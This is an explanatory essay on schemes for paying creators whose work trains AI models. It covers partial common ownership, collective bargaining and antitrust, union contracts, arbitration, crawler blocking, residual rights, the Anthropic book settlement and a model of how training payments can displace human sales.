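A public fund can own a model without putting it to good use. RadicalxChange therefore also discusses *partial common ownership*, an arrangement that combines a recurring fee with a duty to sell:

1. A developer names a price for its most capable model.
2. It pays a percentage of that price to a public fund every year.
3. It must hand the model over to any approved buyer who pays the named price.

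If the model is worth €10 billion to the developer and the fee is 5%, naming the true value costs the developer €500 million a year. Naming €6 billion instead saves €200 million in fees but risks a €4 billion loss in a forced sale. With a 10% chance of a buyer each year, the expected loss is €400 million, so the developer does better by naming the true value. With a 2% chance, the expected loss is only €80 million, and the developer will name the lower price. In this simple case, a low price is worth the risk whenever the yearly chance of a sale is below the fee rate.

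Few organisations could afford a frontier model, and fewer would pass a safety check, so the chance of a private buyer might well be low. RadicalxChange suggests that the government could be the only buyer, as Taiwan's government was for land from 1954 to 1977. The threat to buy works only if the government has billions to spend and would spend them.

The scheme is also harder to run for models than for land, because a developer that hands over a model's weights can secretly keep a copy. It also keeps the engineers who know how to build the next model. RadicalxChange proposes a version in which a public trust owns the model permanently and only the licence to operate it changes hands. That settles who owns the weights, but somebody would still have to check that the previous operator had deleted its copy.

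The most serious objection, which RadicalxChange itself raises, is that the auction would favour the company that expects to earn the most from the AI model, perhaps by making it as addictive as possible. The highest bidder for a plot of land, by contrast, will often use it well. The public can limit what any operator may do, but then the outcome depends on those limits and much less on the auction. As with Sanders's fund, the money would go to the public, so an illustrator whose work trained the model would get the same as everyone else.

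## How creators could gain bargaining power

Most schemes for paying creators depend at some point on somebody agreeing a price with a developer. How well creators do then depends on their *bargaining power*, which is greatest when the developer would lose a lot without a deal and the creators would lose little.

### What each side loses if talks fail

In the earlier example, recipe sites A and B cover the same recipes, so the developer loses nothing if one withdraws but loses 60 if both do. It therefore has no reason to pay either site on its own. If the sites bargain together, lose nothing by refusing, and split the benefit of a deal evenly with the developer, they get 30, or 15 each.

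More generally, let *D* be the developer's loss if talks fail and *S* the sellers' loss. Compared with no deal, a payment *P* leaves the developer better off by *D* − *P* and the sellers better off by *P* + *S*. If they split the total gain evenly, *P* = (*D* − *S*)/2. But a developer with large cash reserves can probably wait longer than a recipe site, and so get more than half of the gain.

| Situation | Developer's loss | Sites' loss | Payment |
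|---|---|---|---|
| Only A refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B refuse together | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| They refuse, but a third site has recipes half as good | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| They refuse, and lose visitors worth 20 by doing so | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| They refuse, but the developer has the old recipes and lacks only new ones worth 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The third row shows why sellers need *exclusivity*, meaning that the developer can't get the same thing elsewhere. A third site with equally good recipes would reduce the pair's payment to zero.

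Sellers also need to stay coordinated, which is hard. While A and B hold out for 30, the developer can offer A a separate deal at 20. A would get more than its share of 15, and the developer would save 10. But B can then offer the same recipes for 19, and the price keeps falling towards the cost of handing over the files. A promise to refuse side deals prevents this only if A and B can hold each other to it.

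Their refusal must also be *enforceable*, because a developer that can copy the recipes anyway will pay no more than it expects to owe in damages. Finally, the developer must *continue to need new work*, because otherwise it can keep using the copies it has, as in the last row.

### What the Hollywood unions have won

American screenwriters and actors meet these conditions better than most creators. Studios constantly need new scripts and performances, and most of the people they want to hire belong to one of two unions. US antitrust law also exempts employees' unions, so members can agree on minimum pay and strike. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike for 148 days and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for 118, partly over AI.

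The writers won some control over how studios use AI on new scripts. According to WGA's *Know Your Rights*, a company can't require a writer to use AI and must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. But Fortune (2023) reported that the contract left studios free to train AI on scripts they owned. The guild only reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law.

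According to WGA's summary, the writers' 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, adds a requirement that a company notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) reports that the studios would not promise any payment, although this was a key union demand.

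The guild seems to have used much of its bargaining power to support its strained health fund instead. It won at least $321 million in additional contributions over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. More than 90% of voting members approved the contract, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*. Health insurance was probably worth more to them than a share of licences that studios have barely begun to sell. TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks* quotes the entertainment lawyer Jonathan Handel, who doesn't expect studios to make another big licensing move until they are sure of the law on fair use.

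The actors did better on *digital replicas*, which are AI-made copies of particular performers. In 2023 SAG-AFTRA won a right to consent and pay when a studio creates or uses one. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out what the union added this year:

- A producer that uses a replica it did not make itself must pay at least a performer's day rate, plus residuals (repeat fees) where a live performance would have earned them.
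- For productions that start shooting from July 2027, a producer needs consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language.
- During a strike, a producer can't use a replica if that use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work.
- Producers declare that they don't intend to put a *synthetic*, an AI-generated character that resembles no identifiable actor, in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". If they break this commitment, the union can go to arbitration and seek more in damages than an actor would have earned.

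The strike rule does the most for the union's future bargaining power, because a strike would cost a studio much less if it could keep filming with replicas. The rule on synthetics is weaker because the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

The actors got much the same terms on training as the writers. A producer must tell the union when it licenses performances to train a publicly available commercial AI system, and must discuss the licence if asked. But this applies only if the producer receives compensation and the customer is an unaffiliated company. A studio that trained its own model, or let a sister company do so, would owe no notice under the clause. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* notes that directors also won transparency about training licences.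 Screen Daily reports that 91.4% of voting SAG-AFTRA members ratified their deal.

The actors' and writers' unions won firm rules about new work but little more than information about old work, probably because their members can refuse new work but can't take back work that studios already own. The unions are also weaker because they negotiate with studios and not with developers such as OpenAI. SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* acknowledges that the union can't control companies with which it has no bargaining relationship.

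### Negotiating together without a union

The novelist and the heron illustrator are self-employed, so antitrust law treats them as businesses. The law generally forbids competing businesses, however small, from agreeing on prices or jointly refusing a customer. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against self-employed lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. Illustrators who jointly refused to license their drawings to a developer could face the same charge.

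American licensing collectives often reduce this risk by leaving members free to make their own deals, as the Internet Licensing Collective does. This also removes much of the collective's bargaining power, because a developer that dislikes its price can approach a member site directly.

The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 gives farmers an exemption from antitrust law that lets them sell their produce through a joint association at a common price. The association must either give each member one vote or limit its dividends to 8% a year, and it may not handle more produce from outsiders than from members. The secretary of agriculture can intervene if it raises prices unduly. Courts have read the exemption narrowly, and in 1978 the Supreme Court denied it to an association of chicken producers because some of its members were not farmers.

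A similar law could let illustrators form a selling association and exclude stock-photo libraries from it. Illustrators would still lack the farmers' other advantage, because a dairy needs fresh milk every day and can't copy last week's milk.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress consider letting rightsholders negotiate jointly with AI companies without antitrust liability. *White House Publishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Baker Botts, agrees that such negotiations could raise antitrust concerns without legislation. But the White House says this law should not address whether or when a developer needs a licence. It believes that training on copyrighted works is legal, but wants the courts to decide. In September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defence,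 according to Giella's *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (2026).

The administration would therefore let A and B coordinate while arguing in court that the developer may use their recipes regardless of what they decide. If the courts agree, joint negotiation over training will be worth little to anyone whose work developers can already copy. It could still help people who sell material that developers can't reach, such as paywalled archives and newly commissioned work.

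A House bill from June 2026, the *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would go further by protecting joint refusal as well as joint negotiation. It covers musicians and songwriters who own their copyrights and either earned less than $1 million from licensing them in the previous year or count as small businesses. Supporters include the Recording Academy and groups from the independent music business, according to *Indie Artists May Soon Negotiate Directly with AI, Streamers* (Houghton, 2026). One of the bill's findings describes site A's problem: a platform can ignore a musician who turns down its terms, because losing one artist rarely makes the service less attractive.

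The bill has a drafting gap. It includes generative AI companies among those musicians may bargain with or refuse, but two of its conditions mention only large music platforms. The bill protects coordination only if it is necessary for talks with such a platform and involves no one except platforms and the musicians. On a literal reading, musicians could lose their protection by negotiating with an AI company. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

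Another bill, the TRAIN Act, would make refusal easier to enforce. Giella explains that it would give copyright holders access to training records, so they could find out whether a developer had used their work.

### An arbitrator when talks fail

Compulsory arbitration changes what a developer can expect if it walks away. In April 2026 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (2026) called on member states to introduce final-offer arbitration, the method described earlier for setting levy rates. States are free to ignore the resolution. The explanatory report by Jensen (2026), which has the same title, describes the Danish procedure behind the idea:

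1. Either side can ask the culture minister for arbitration if the other has refused to negotiate or broken off talks, or if the talks seem unlikely to succeed. The other side has to take part.
2. The minister appoints the arbitrator, with two experts alongside in cases of major economic or social importance.
3. The arbitrator chooses one side's proposal and cannot amend it.
4. In choosing, the arbitrator weighs the value of the content to the platform, the cost of producing it, and the effects on society and competition.
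5. The winning side can have the decision enforced.

If both sides expect an arbitrator to award A and B about 25, the developer has little reason to hold out for less. But the award would depend heavily on how the arbitrator measures value. A is worth nothing to the developer when measured alone, so the two sites would still need to bring their case together. It would help them if the arbitrator considered production costs, since testing recipes takes time and money even if someone else has done it too.

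Denmark based its procedure on Australia's news bargaining code, which became law in early 2021. Meta blocked news on Facebook in Australia for about a week before the final vote, and relented when the government softened the bill. Jensen credits the code with getting Google and Meta to negotiate. They made more than 30 deals with Australian news businesses, and Rod Sims, who then ran the competition regulator, valued them at over A$200 million a year. The threat of arbitration was enough to secure these deals, and no arbitrator ever decided a case because the government never formally applied the code to either company.

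Australia's bargaining law stopped being enough to secure payment once Meta decided it could do without news. Meta began blocking news in Canada in August 2023, when a similar law was about to take effect there, and in March 2024 it announced it would not renew its Australian deals. Google, whose search engine would be much less useful without news, agreed to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year. In December 2024 the Australian government proposed a charge on large platforms that they could reduce by signing deals, so that dropping news would no longer save them money. Jensen suggests considering a duty to carry news for similar reasons.

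A chatbot's operator could likewise stop fetching news, though its answers about current events would suffer. But it couldn't avoid paying for past training this way, because the copying has already happened. A code aimed at training would therefore be harder to avoid than Australia's was, if it covered copies made abroad.

The Australian deals also left some publishers out. Meta refused to negotiate with the public broadcaster SBS or The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics. Regional newspapers did better through their association, Country Press Australia, which obtained the regulator's permission to bargain for them as a group.

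### Strikes, blocked crawlers and tolls

Creators can also withhold work without waiting for a new law. In a *data strike*, people coordinate to withdraw data or refuse to produce more, and the effect grows faster than the number of people who join. For example, the €1 billion model described earlier was trained on a billion equally useful pages, and its value is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.1. If a share *x* of the pages disappeared and the developer had to retrain without them, the model would lose 1 − (1 − *x*)^0.1 of its value.

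| Pages withdrawn | Developer's loss | Loss per withdrawn page |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €10 million | 10 cents |
| 50% | €67 million | 13 cents |
| 90% | €206 million | 23 cents |

Each creator who joins a strike gives the others more bargaining power. But even if 90% of the pages' owners joined, an even split would bring them about 11 cents a page, so strikes make more sense for groups whose work is hard to replace.

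Strikers have mostly confronted the sites that hold their data. Thousands of Reddit forums closed temporarily in June 2023 to protest against new charges for outside apps, but Reddit kept the charges. In May 2024 some Stack Overflow users tried to delete or deface their answers after the site made a deal with OpenAI. The site restored the answers and suspended some accounts. Neither group could enforce its refusal, because its members had given the site broad rights to whatever they posted. Stack Overflow's moderators had more success in 2023 when they stopped doing new work in a dispute over AI-written answers. The company negotiated with them, and they ended the strike after about two months.

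Website owners can also block crawlers. The usual robots.txt file is only a request to stay away. TollBit, a company that charges crawlers for access to websites, found that about 13% of AI bots' page requests ignored these files in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. TollBit has a commercial interest in a high figure, but this one may be too low because nobody can count the bots that successfully pose as human readers.

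Cloudflare and similar companies can refuse the connection itself, which works better as long as they recognise the crawler. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to enter sites that had blocked them. Perplexity disputed this.

Two newer tools let sites charge for access. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), the standard behind the Internet Licensing Collective, lets a site state its terms, such as a fee for each visit or each use in an answer, in a file that crawlers can read. Under pay-per-crawl, which Cloudflare introduced in July 2025, the site's server responds to a crawler with a price and sends the page only if the crawler's operator agrees to pay.

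RSL's terms don't keep crawlers out on their own, so enforcing them depends on blocking or the courts. Pay-per-crawl lets a site enforce a refusal, but each site sets its own price, so competing sites can still undercut each other. The record of actual payment is short. RSL's collective signed its first customer, Yahoo, fourteen months after RSL launched.

Google is the hardest company to refuse, because a publisher that blocks its crawler can lose its search traffic. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation that, according to Jensen, is examining whether Google uses publishers' articles for AI answers without paying them fairly or letting them refuse unless they give up search traffic. The European Publishers Council filed a complaint in February 2026, arguing that Google's opt-out tools either fail to prevent AI use or make publishers lose much of their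 visibility.

If the Commission made Google separate the two uses, A and B could refuse without losing visitors. In the table of bargaining outcomes, their loss would drop from 20 to zero and their payment would rise from 20 to 30. Competition law could therefore strengthen publishers' bargaining position considerably without a change to copyright.

### Collective bargaining over information

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, would combine several of these channels. Organisations representing journalists, researchers, artists or online communities would control the rights to their members' information. They would negotiate with AI companies about payment, permitted uses and reporting. The argument runs as follows:

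1. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero.
2. People can earn money from producing it only if something holds copying or use back, such as copyright, secrecy, or the difficulty of drawing insights from a mass of material.
3. AI removes much of that difficulty, and can also extract the facts and ideas that copyright doesn't protect.
4. The benefits of public information therefore go increasingly to whoever has the most capital to exploit it, and everyone else has less reason to publish.

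Vincent and colleagues fear an extreme outcome, a "capital singularity", in which a few actors, or even one, control most of the world's wealth and information. This is much more speculative than the four steps. They propose instead that trusted representatives hold information and release it gradually and on conditions, so that it is neither a private secret nor free for anyone to exploit.

Producers would form joint ventures, sector by sector, and close off the ways developers get material without negotiating. Competition authorities would publish guidance confirming that these ventures are legal. Researchers would improve the methods for estimating data's value, so negotiators could tell a good offer from a bad one. Vincent and colleagues consider legal protection the most basic requirement, because people who fear an antitrust case may not organise. They add that American states might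 be able to shield these ventures from federal antitrust law.

The plan addresses both coordination and enforceable refusal, but it offers little to keep a coalition together. Members of any such venture would be tempted by side deals, as Site A is by the offer of 20, yet Vincent and colleagues mention free-riding only in a footnote. They also doubt that ordinary regulation will succeed, partly because AI companies have great political influence. That influence could also block the antitrust protection their own plan needs, although the White House's support for joint negotiation suggests that this protection is one of the easier measures to obtain.

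Preventing AI companies from training on work without negotiating would also hurt readers. A bread forum that hides its answers from crawlers may also hide them from beginners who need help. Vincent and colleagues mention one possible compromise, an open licence that excludes market leaders. Readers and small developers could then use the material freely, but the forum would have to stop the leading companies from getting it through third parties.

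### When joint bargaining does harm

A and B act as a cartel when they agree not to undercut each other. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "labor cartel" conditions can be unhealthy for markets. The effect depends on whether the sellers' works can substitute for each other. A's and B's works can, so bargaining jointly raises their payment from 0 to 30.

By contrast, owners of works that complement each other get less by negotiating together. In the earlier example, code and mathematics were worth 20 each alone and 60 together. If their owners negotiate separately, each can threaten the developer with a loss of 40 and gets 20, for a total of 40. If they negotiate together, they can threaten a loss of 60 and get 30 in total.

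Sellers of complements would therefore rather stay apart, while sellers of substitutes gain most by joining together. This is a problem for the "big-tent" coalition that Vincent and colleagues want across creative work, science and online communities. Associations within one field are more likely to last, but competition authorities also have the most reason to worry about them.

A higher price isn't always bad. If a single powerful buyer has been holding the price below what good new recipes cost to create, a joint price can lead sites to produce them again. For existing recipes, it mostly moves money from the AI developer to the sites.

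Large members can also take over an association and run it for their own benefit. In 2013 Dairy Farmers of America, the largest US dairy cooperative, agreed to pay $140 million to settle a lawsuit by farmers in the south-east, who accused it of helping to hold down the price of their milk. The cooperative denied wrongdoing. Giving each member one vote reduces this danger, and so does the $1 million limit in the musicians' bill. But the limit leaves out the catalogues that a developer would miss most, so a company that has licensed the major labels might lose very little if every small musician refused to license their work.

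Small developers would probably also be harmed. A start-up for which A's and B's recipes are worth 10 can't pay a price of 30, and excluding it loses that 10 for no benefit, since its use of the recipes wouldn't stop anyone else from using them. The start-up could afford a price set as a share of its revenue. The musicians' bill doesn't protect such companies. It covers music platforms only if they earn more than $100 million a year from distributing music, but it covers generative AI companies of any size, so musicians could jointly boycott one with two employees.

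A company that both hosts creators' work and trains models can shut out rivals without forming a cartel. Jensen reports that the Commission's investigation of Google also covers YouTube. Creators who upload videos there must let Google use them and receive nothing for training, while YouTube's rules forbid competing developers from training on the same videos.

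## Who receives the money and what payment does to creators' markets

The musicians' bill covers only people who own their copyrights. Many professional creators have signed theirs over to a publisher, label or studio, so even when a developer pays a good price, the person who made the work may receive little of it. The creator's share depends on how the money is distributed, and often on a contract that predates generative AI.

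### €100 for a novel

If a developer pays €100 to train on a novel, the money could go to the publisher under a direct deal or to a collecting society under a voluntary licence. It could also go to a collecting society under an *unwaivable remuneration right*, which gives the novelist a legal claim to payment that no contract can remove.

Assume that the society keeps 15% for its costs, slightly more than GEMA does, and sends half of the rest to the publisher and half to the novelist. Real splits vary, but HarperCollins shares its AI fees equally with authors, and Infojustice notes that authors and producers sometimes split payments under European copyright exceptions 50/50. The novelist then receives:

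| What the novelist's contract provides | Direct deal | Collective licence | Unwaivable right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of licence income | €50 | €42.50 | €42.50 |
| A quarter of licence income | €25 | €42.50 | €42.50 |
| A flat fee and no later income | €0 | €42.50 | €42.50 |
| A flat fee, with any society payments signed over too | €0 | €0 | €42.50 |

A novelist with a good contract does slightly worse under a collective licence than under a direct deal because of the society's costs, but novelists in the second and third rows do much better under the collective licence. Journalists at *Le Monde*, who get 25% of its licensing revenue, are in a similar position to the novelist in the second row. In the last row, the society has to send the novelist's half to the publisher as well.

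Under a direct deal, even a novelist with a good contract may receive no cash. An advance is an early payment of royalties. If a publisher advanced €10,000 and has earned back only €6,000, it can usually put the novelist's €50 towards the remaining €4,000. Money that a society pays to authors directly normally doesn't go towards the advance.

HarperCollins authors get $2,500 a book from a direct deal, while a 1.5% levy might bring each creator about €100 a year. But direct deals are mostly between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders, as Open Future points out, so many novelists will never be offered one.

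Music works in much the same way. According to *Dream machine* (2026), recent AI deals, such as Universal Music's alliance with Stability AI, cover whole catalogues. The label or publisher gives permission and then pays creators through its existing royalty system, so their old contracts determine what they get. A violinist who played on someone else's record may have earned little more than a session fee.

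The American Federation of Musicians, the union for such players, launched a campaign in October 2026 for consent, credit and compensation when labels license recordings to AI companies. It was due to resume contract talks on 3 November with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) argues that the dispute is not only about another royalty but also about whether owning the copyright in a recording lets a label bargain away the performers' interests.

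### A right that creators can't sign away

A *residual* right is one that a creator keeps after transferring the exclusive rights in a work. Since 1992, EU law has given authors and performers such a right when shops rent out their records and films, and Belgium's right to payment for streaming is similar. A residual right has to be unwaivable because publishers would otherwise put a waiver in their standard contracts, and most first-time novelists would sign it.

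EU law also entitles authors to "appropriate and proportionate" pay when they license or transfer their rights. But enforcing this means confronting the company that may commission the author's next book. *Author remuneration in the streaming age* (Senftleben and Izyumenko, 2025) examines how well such rules work on Spotify, Netflix and YouTube, where the same worry about authors' pay predates generative AI.

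A new right doesn't necessarily bring in new money. Suppose the law makes the developer pay €20 for the novelist's residual right, but the novel is worth only €100 to the developer. The developer will offer the publisher €80. A novelist who is entitled to half of that gets €40 from the publisher and, after the society's costs, €17 from the right, for a total of €57 instead of the €50 they would get without the right. A novelist on a flat fee gets €17 instead of nothing.

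The publisher can try to recover its loss by paying a smaller advance for the next book. In the first case it lost €10. If it cuts the advance by that much, the novelist ends up with €47, which is €3 less than before the right existed, because €3 has gone to the society. Competition for good novelists may prevent such a large cut. The publisher can't reduce the advance for books already under contract, so an unwaivable right is most valuable to the creators of existing works. The incentive argument for payment is also weakest for these works.

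### Authors' human rights and companies' property

Campaigners for stronger copyright often appeal to human rights. The European Parliament's March resolution called widespread infringement by AI companies a clear violation of "creators' fundamental rights". Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, examines such claims in a paper of 16 October 2026, *A Human Right to AI Remuneration?* Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, gives the main steps of her argument:

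1. A UN covenant in force since 1976 gives everyone the right to benefit from the moral and material interests in works of which they are the author.
2. Publishers, labels and studios often acquire the copyright from the author by contract.
3. Stronger copyright may therefore bring these companies more money without improving authors' pay.
4. So a scheme that pays copyright owners can't be assumed to protect authors' human rights.

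Izyumenko thinks it only fair that creators share in the value AI companies get from their work, but she worries that a scheme adopted in creators' name may leave them "with little or nothing".

The UN committee that monitors the covenant made a similar distinction in 2005. It said that companies do not hold this right, which protects authors' personal link to their work and the income they need for an adequate standard of living. It also said that a one-time payment can be enough. The covenant therefore supports paying the novelist but doesn't establish a right to a royalty every time a developer trains a model.

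European human-rights law also protects property, including companies' property, which gives publishers a reason to object if a government takes away rights they have paid for. But this protection doesn't mean that paying a publisher counts as paying the author.

Rijo reports that Izyumenko also finds a weakness in each of the two usual remedies, a general levy for culture and a residual right for each creator. One problem with a levy is that the covenant's wording protects an author's interest in a particular work, while a fund that gives grants for new books may pay nothing to the novelist whose old books the developer used.

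American musicians had a similar dispute over records. In 1948 the American Federation of Musicians, under James Petrillo, ended its ban on recording when the record companies agreed to pay into a trust fund, which paid musicians to play free public concerts. Many of the Los Angeles musicians who made the recordings came to resent funding other musicians' concerts, and in 1958 some of them set up a rival union. *Dream machine* predicts an AI version of the 1948 settlement that combines catalogue deals with royalties for each output.

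A residual right avoids that problem because the money goes to the person who made the work. But it yields money only if someone has to pay for the use, and under the EU's mining exception developers often don't have to. Geiger's statutory licence would require them to pay.

### The $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement

The settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic* is an example of such a division. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over about 500,000 books that it had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, from the United States District Court for the Northern District of California, calls it the largest copyright class-action settlement in history.

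Each book gets the same amount, whether it is a bestseller or an obscure monograph. For most books, the author and publisher split the money equally unless one of them claims a different share under their contract. Textbooks and other educational works have no default split because their contracts vary too much. An author who sold the rights in return for royalties can claim a share, but if the book was a work for hire, the publisher receives everything.

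The lawyers planned to ask for up to 25% of the fund. At that maximum, an author would receive:

| | Per book |
|---|---|
| Share of the fund | $3,000 |
| Left after lawyers' fees of 25% | $2,250 |
| Author's half | $1,125 |
| Author's first instalment | $788 |

The true amounts could be lower, because administrative costs also come out of the fund. They could also be higher, because the court may have awarded the lawyers less and money for unclaimed books goes to claimed ones.

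A judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, as ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported. She rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website lists the first payments for the week of 23 November, at about 70% of each award. The rest will follow Anthropic's final contribution to the fund, due in September 2027.

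The $3,000 settled a dispute about pirated copies, so it is not the market price for training on a book. A different judge had already ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use. Anthropic stated that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The settlement releases past claims over training on the listed books, but it does not license Anthropic to train on them in future, and authors can still sue over what its models produce.

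The amount depended more on American rules on damages. A court can award between $200 and $150,000 for each infringed work without proof of actual loss. For 500,000 books, the range was $100 million to $75 billion. If Anthropic had won on fair use, it would have owed nothing. A trial was due within months, and both sides had good reason to settle.

The same rules excluded most of the downloaded books. To qualify, a book needed a standard book number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. According to the notice, 7 million works were downloaded, so only about one in fourteen was covered. Many foreign authors never register their work in the United States, and a novelist whose publisher had neglected to register the book would get nothing. Publishers could also withdraw a book from the settlement, and its author then lost the payment too.

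### When payment takes away customers

Paying creators for training data might affect their other income, though the examples so far have assumed it does not. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor, Yang and Yao show how this could happen, using a model of a platform that sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside output from its own AI system.

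Suppose a platform sells pictures by two illustrators at one price and AI pictures at another. Each illustrator gets 30% of the revenue from their own sales and must pay to maintain a portfolio. An illustrator who can't cover that cost leaves, and the platform can no longer train AI on their pictures. Buyers have different tastes, and AI trained on both portfolios can match any buyer's taste exactly.

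If the law requires payment, the platform must also divide 30% of its AI revenue equally among the illustrators who allow training. The table applies the formulas to the paper's numerical example, converted to 1,000 buyers and amounts in euros.

| | No payment for training | Payment required |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an illustrator's picture | €3.51 | €6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | €5.50 | €5.50 |
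| Buyers from the better illustrator | 349 | 75 |
| Buyers from the weaker illustrator | 49 | 0 |
| Buyers of AI pictures | 602 | 925 |
| Better illustrator's gain after costs | €277 | €814 |
| Weaker illustrator's gain after costs | €0 | €712 |
| Consumers' gain | €621 | €28 |
| Platform's profit | €4,289 | €3,889 |
| Total gain | €5,187 | €5,443 |

Without payment for training, the weaker illustrator's only income is €52 from sales, which just covers the cost of staying. If the platform raised the price of illustrators' pictures to €3.60, nine of the illustrator's 49 buyers would switch to AI and the income would fall to €43. The illustrator would then leave, and the AI pictures would get worse. The platform therefore keeps the price of illustrators' pictures low enough for the illustrator to stay.

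Once the platform has to pay for training, it no longer needs to protect sales of human-made pictures. The weaker illustrator's share of AI revenue is €763, which is enough to keep the illustrator on the platform even with no customers. The platform raises the price of human-made pictures to €6.25, and most buyers switch to its AI pictures, although these are no better or cheaper than before.

The two illustrators together gain €1,249. Buyers lose €593, because those who still want a human picture pay more and those who switch pay exactly what the AI picture is worth to them. The platform loses €400, so it would not choose to pay in this case. It would pay voluntarily if the illustrators' costs of staying were higher, with the weaker one's above about €85, because keeping human work cheap enough would then cost it more than sharing AI revenue.

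The total still rises by €256 because the AI pictures fit buyers' tastes better. This assumes that prompting takes no effort. In the example, if buyers would pay more than about €3.60 to avoid the effort of getting the right picture, the weaker illustrator would have customers again.

Better AI strengthens the effect. When AI pictures are as good as the better illustrator's, all 1,000 buyers choose AI at €7 each, and both illustrators earn money only from payments for training data. Each receives €1,050 before costs, more than either did in the table. This result may satisfy people who want creators to have an income, but it will not satisfy those who want people to keep buying human work. The model also leaves out the commissions and reputation that an illustrator without customers may lose.

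### Paying by quality

Luo and colleagues also replace the equal division with one based on how much each creator's work improves the AI output. In the example, this moves €208 from the weaker illustrator to the better one. The new division is arguably fairer, but prices and sales stay the same, and the weaker illustrator still has no customers.

Weighting payments by quality can also lead people to leave. If the weaker illustrator's pictures were only about a tenth as useful for training as the example assumes, a quality-weighted payment would no longer cover the €52 cost of staying. An equal division would still cover it, because each person's share doesn't depend on the size of their contribution.

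*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) favours paying after the fact, in proportion to both a work's contribution and the revenue it generates. This is because a platform that prices datasets in advance may attract large numbers of AI-made or careless uploads that it may be unable to detect reliably. For the illustrators, though, the platform could still raise the price of human work even if payments were tied to revenue.

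### Stock libraries and the open web

The displacement model fits stock-picture libraries such as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock. These companies sell contributors' pictures and also offer AI pictures from models trained on that work. They can use prices to shift buyers between the two, and they need contributors to keep supplying new work.

A developer that scraped a novel from the web, by contrast, doesn't set the novel's price or run the bookshop, and it keeps its copy whatever happens to the novelist. It had no reason to protect the novelist's sales before it paid for training, so paying can't take that reason away. The novelist may still lose readers to AI, whether or not the developer pays.

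The model fits even a stock library less well if the library's contracts let it keep using old pictures after a contributor leaves. Luo and colleagues accept that such perpetual rights would give the platform less reason to preserve human sales. They also assume that each creator's quality is fixed and that the platform charges one price for both creators' pictures. In practice, a library might let the weaker illustrator charge less, and an illustrator living on training payments would have to decide how much effort to put into the next drawing.
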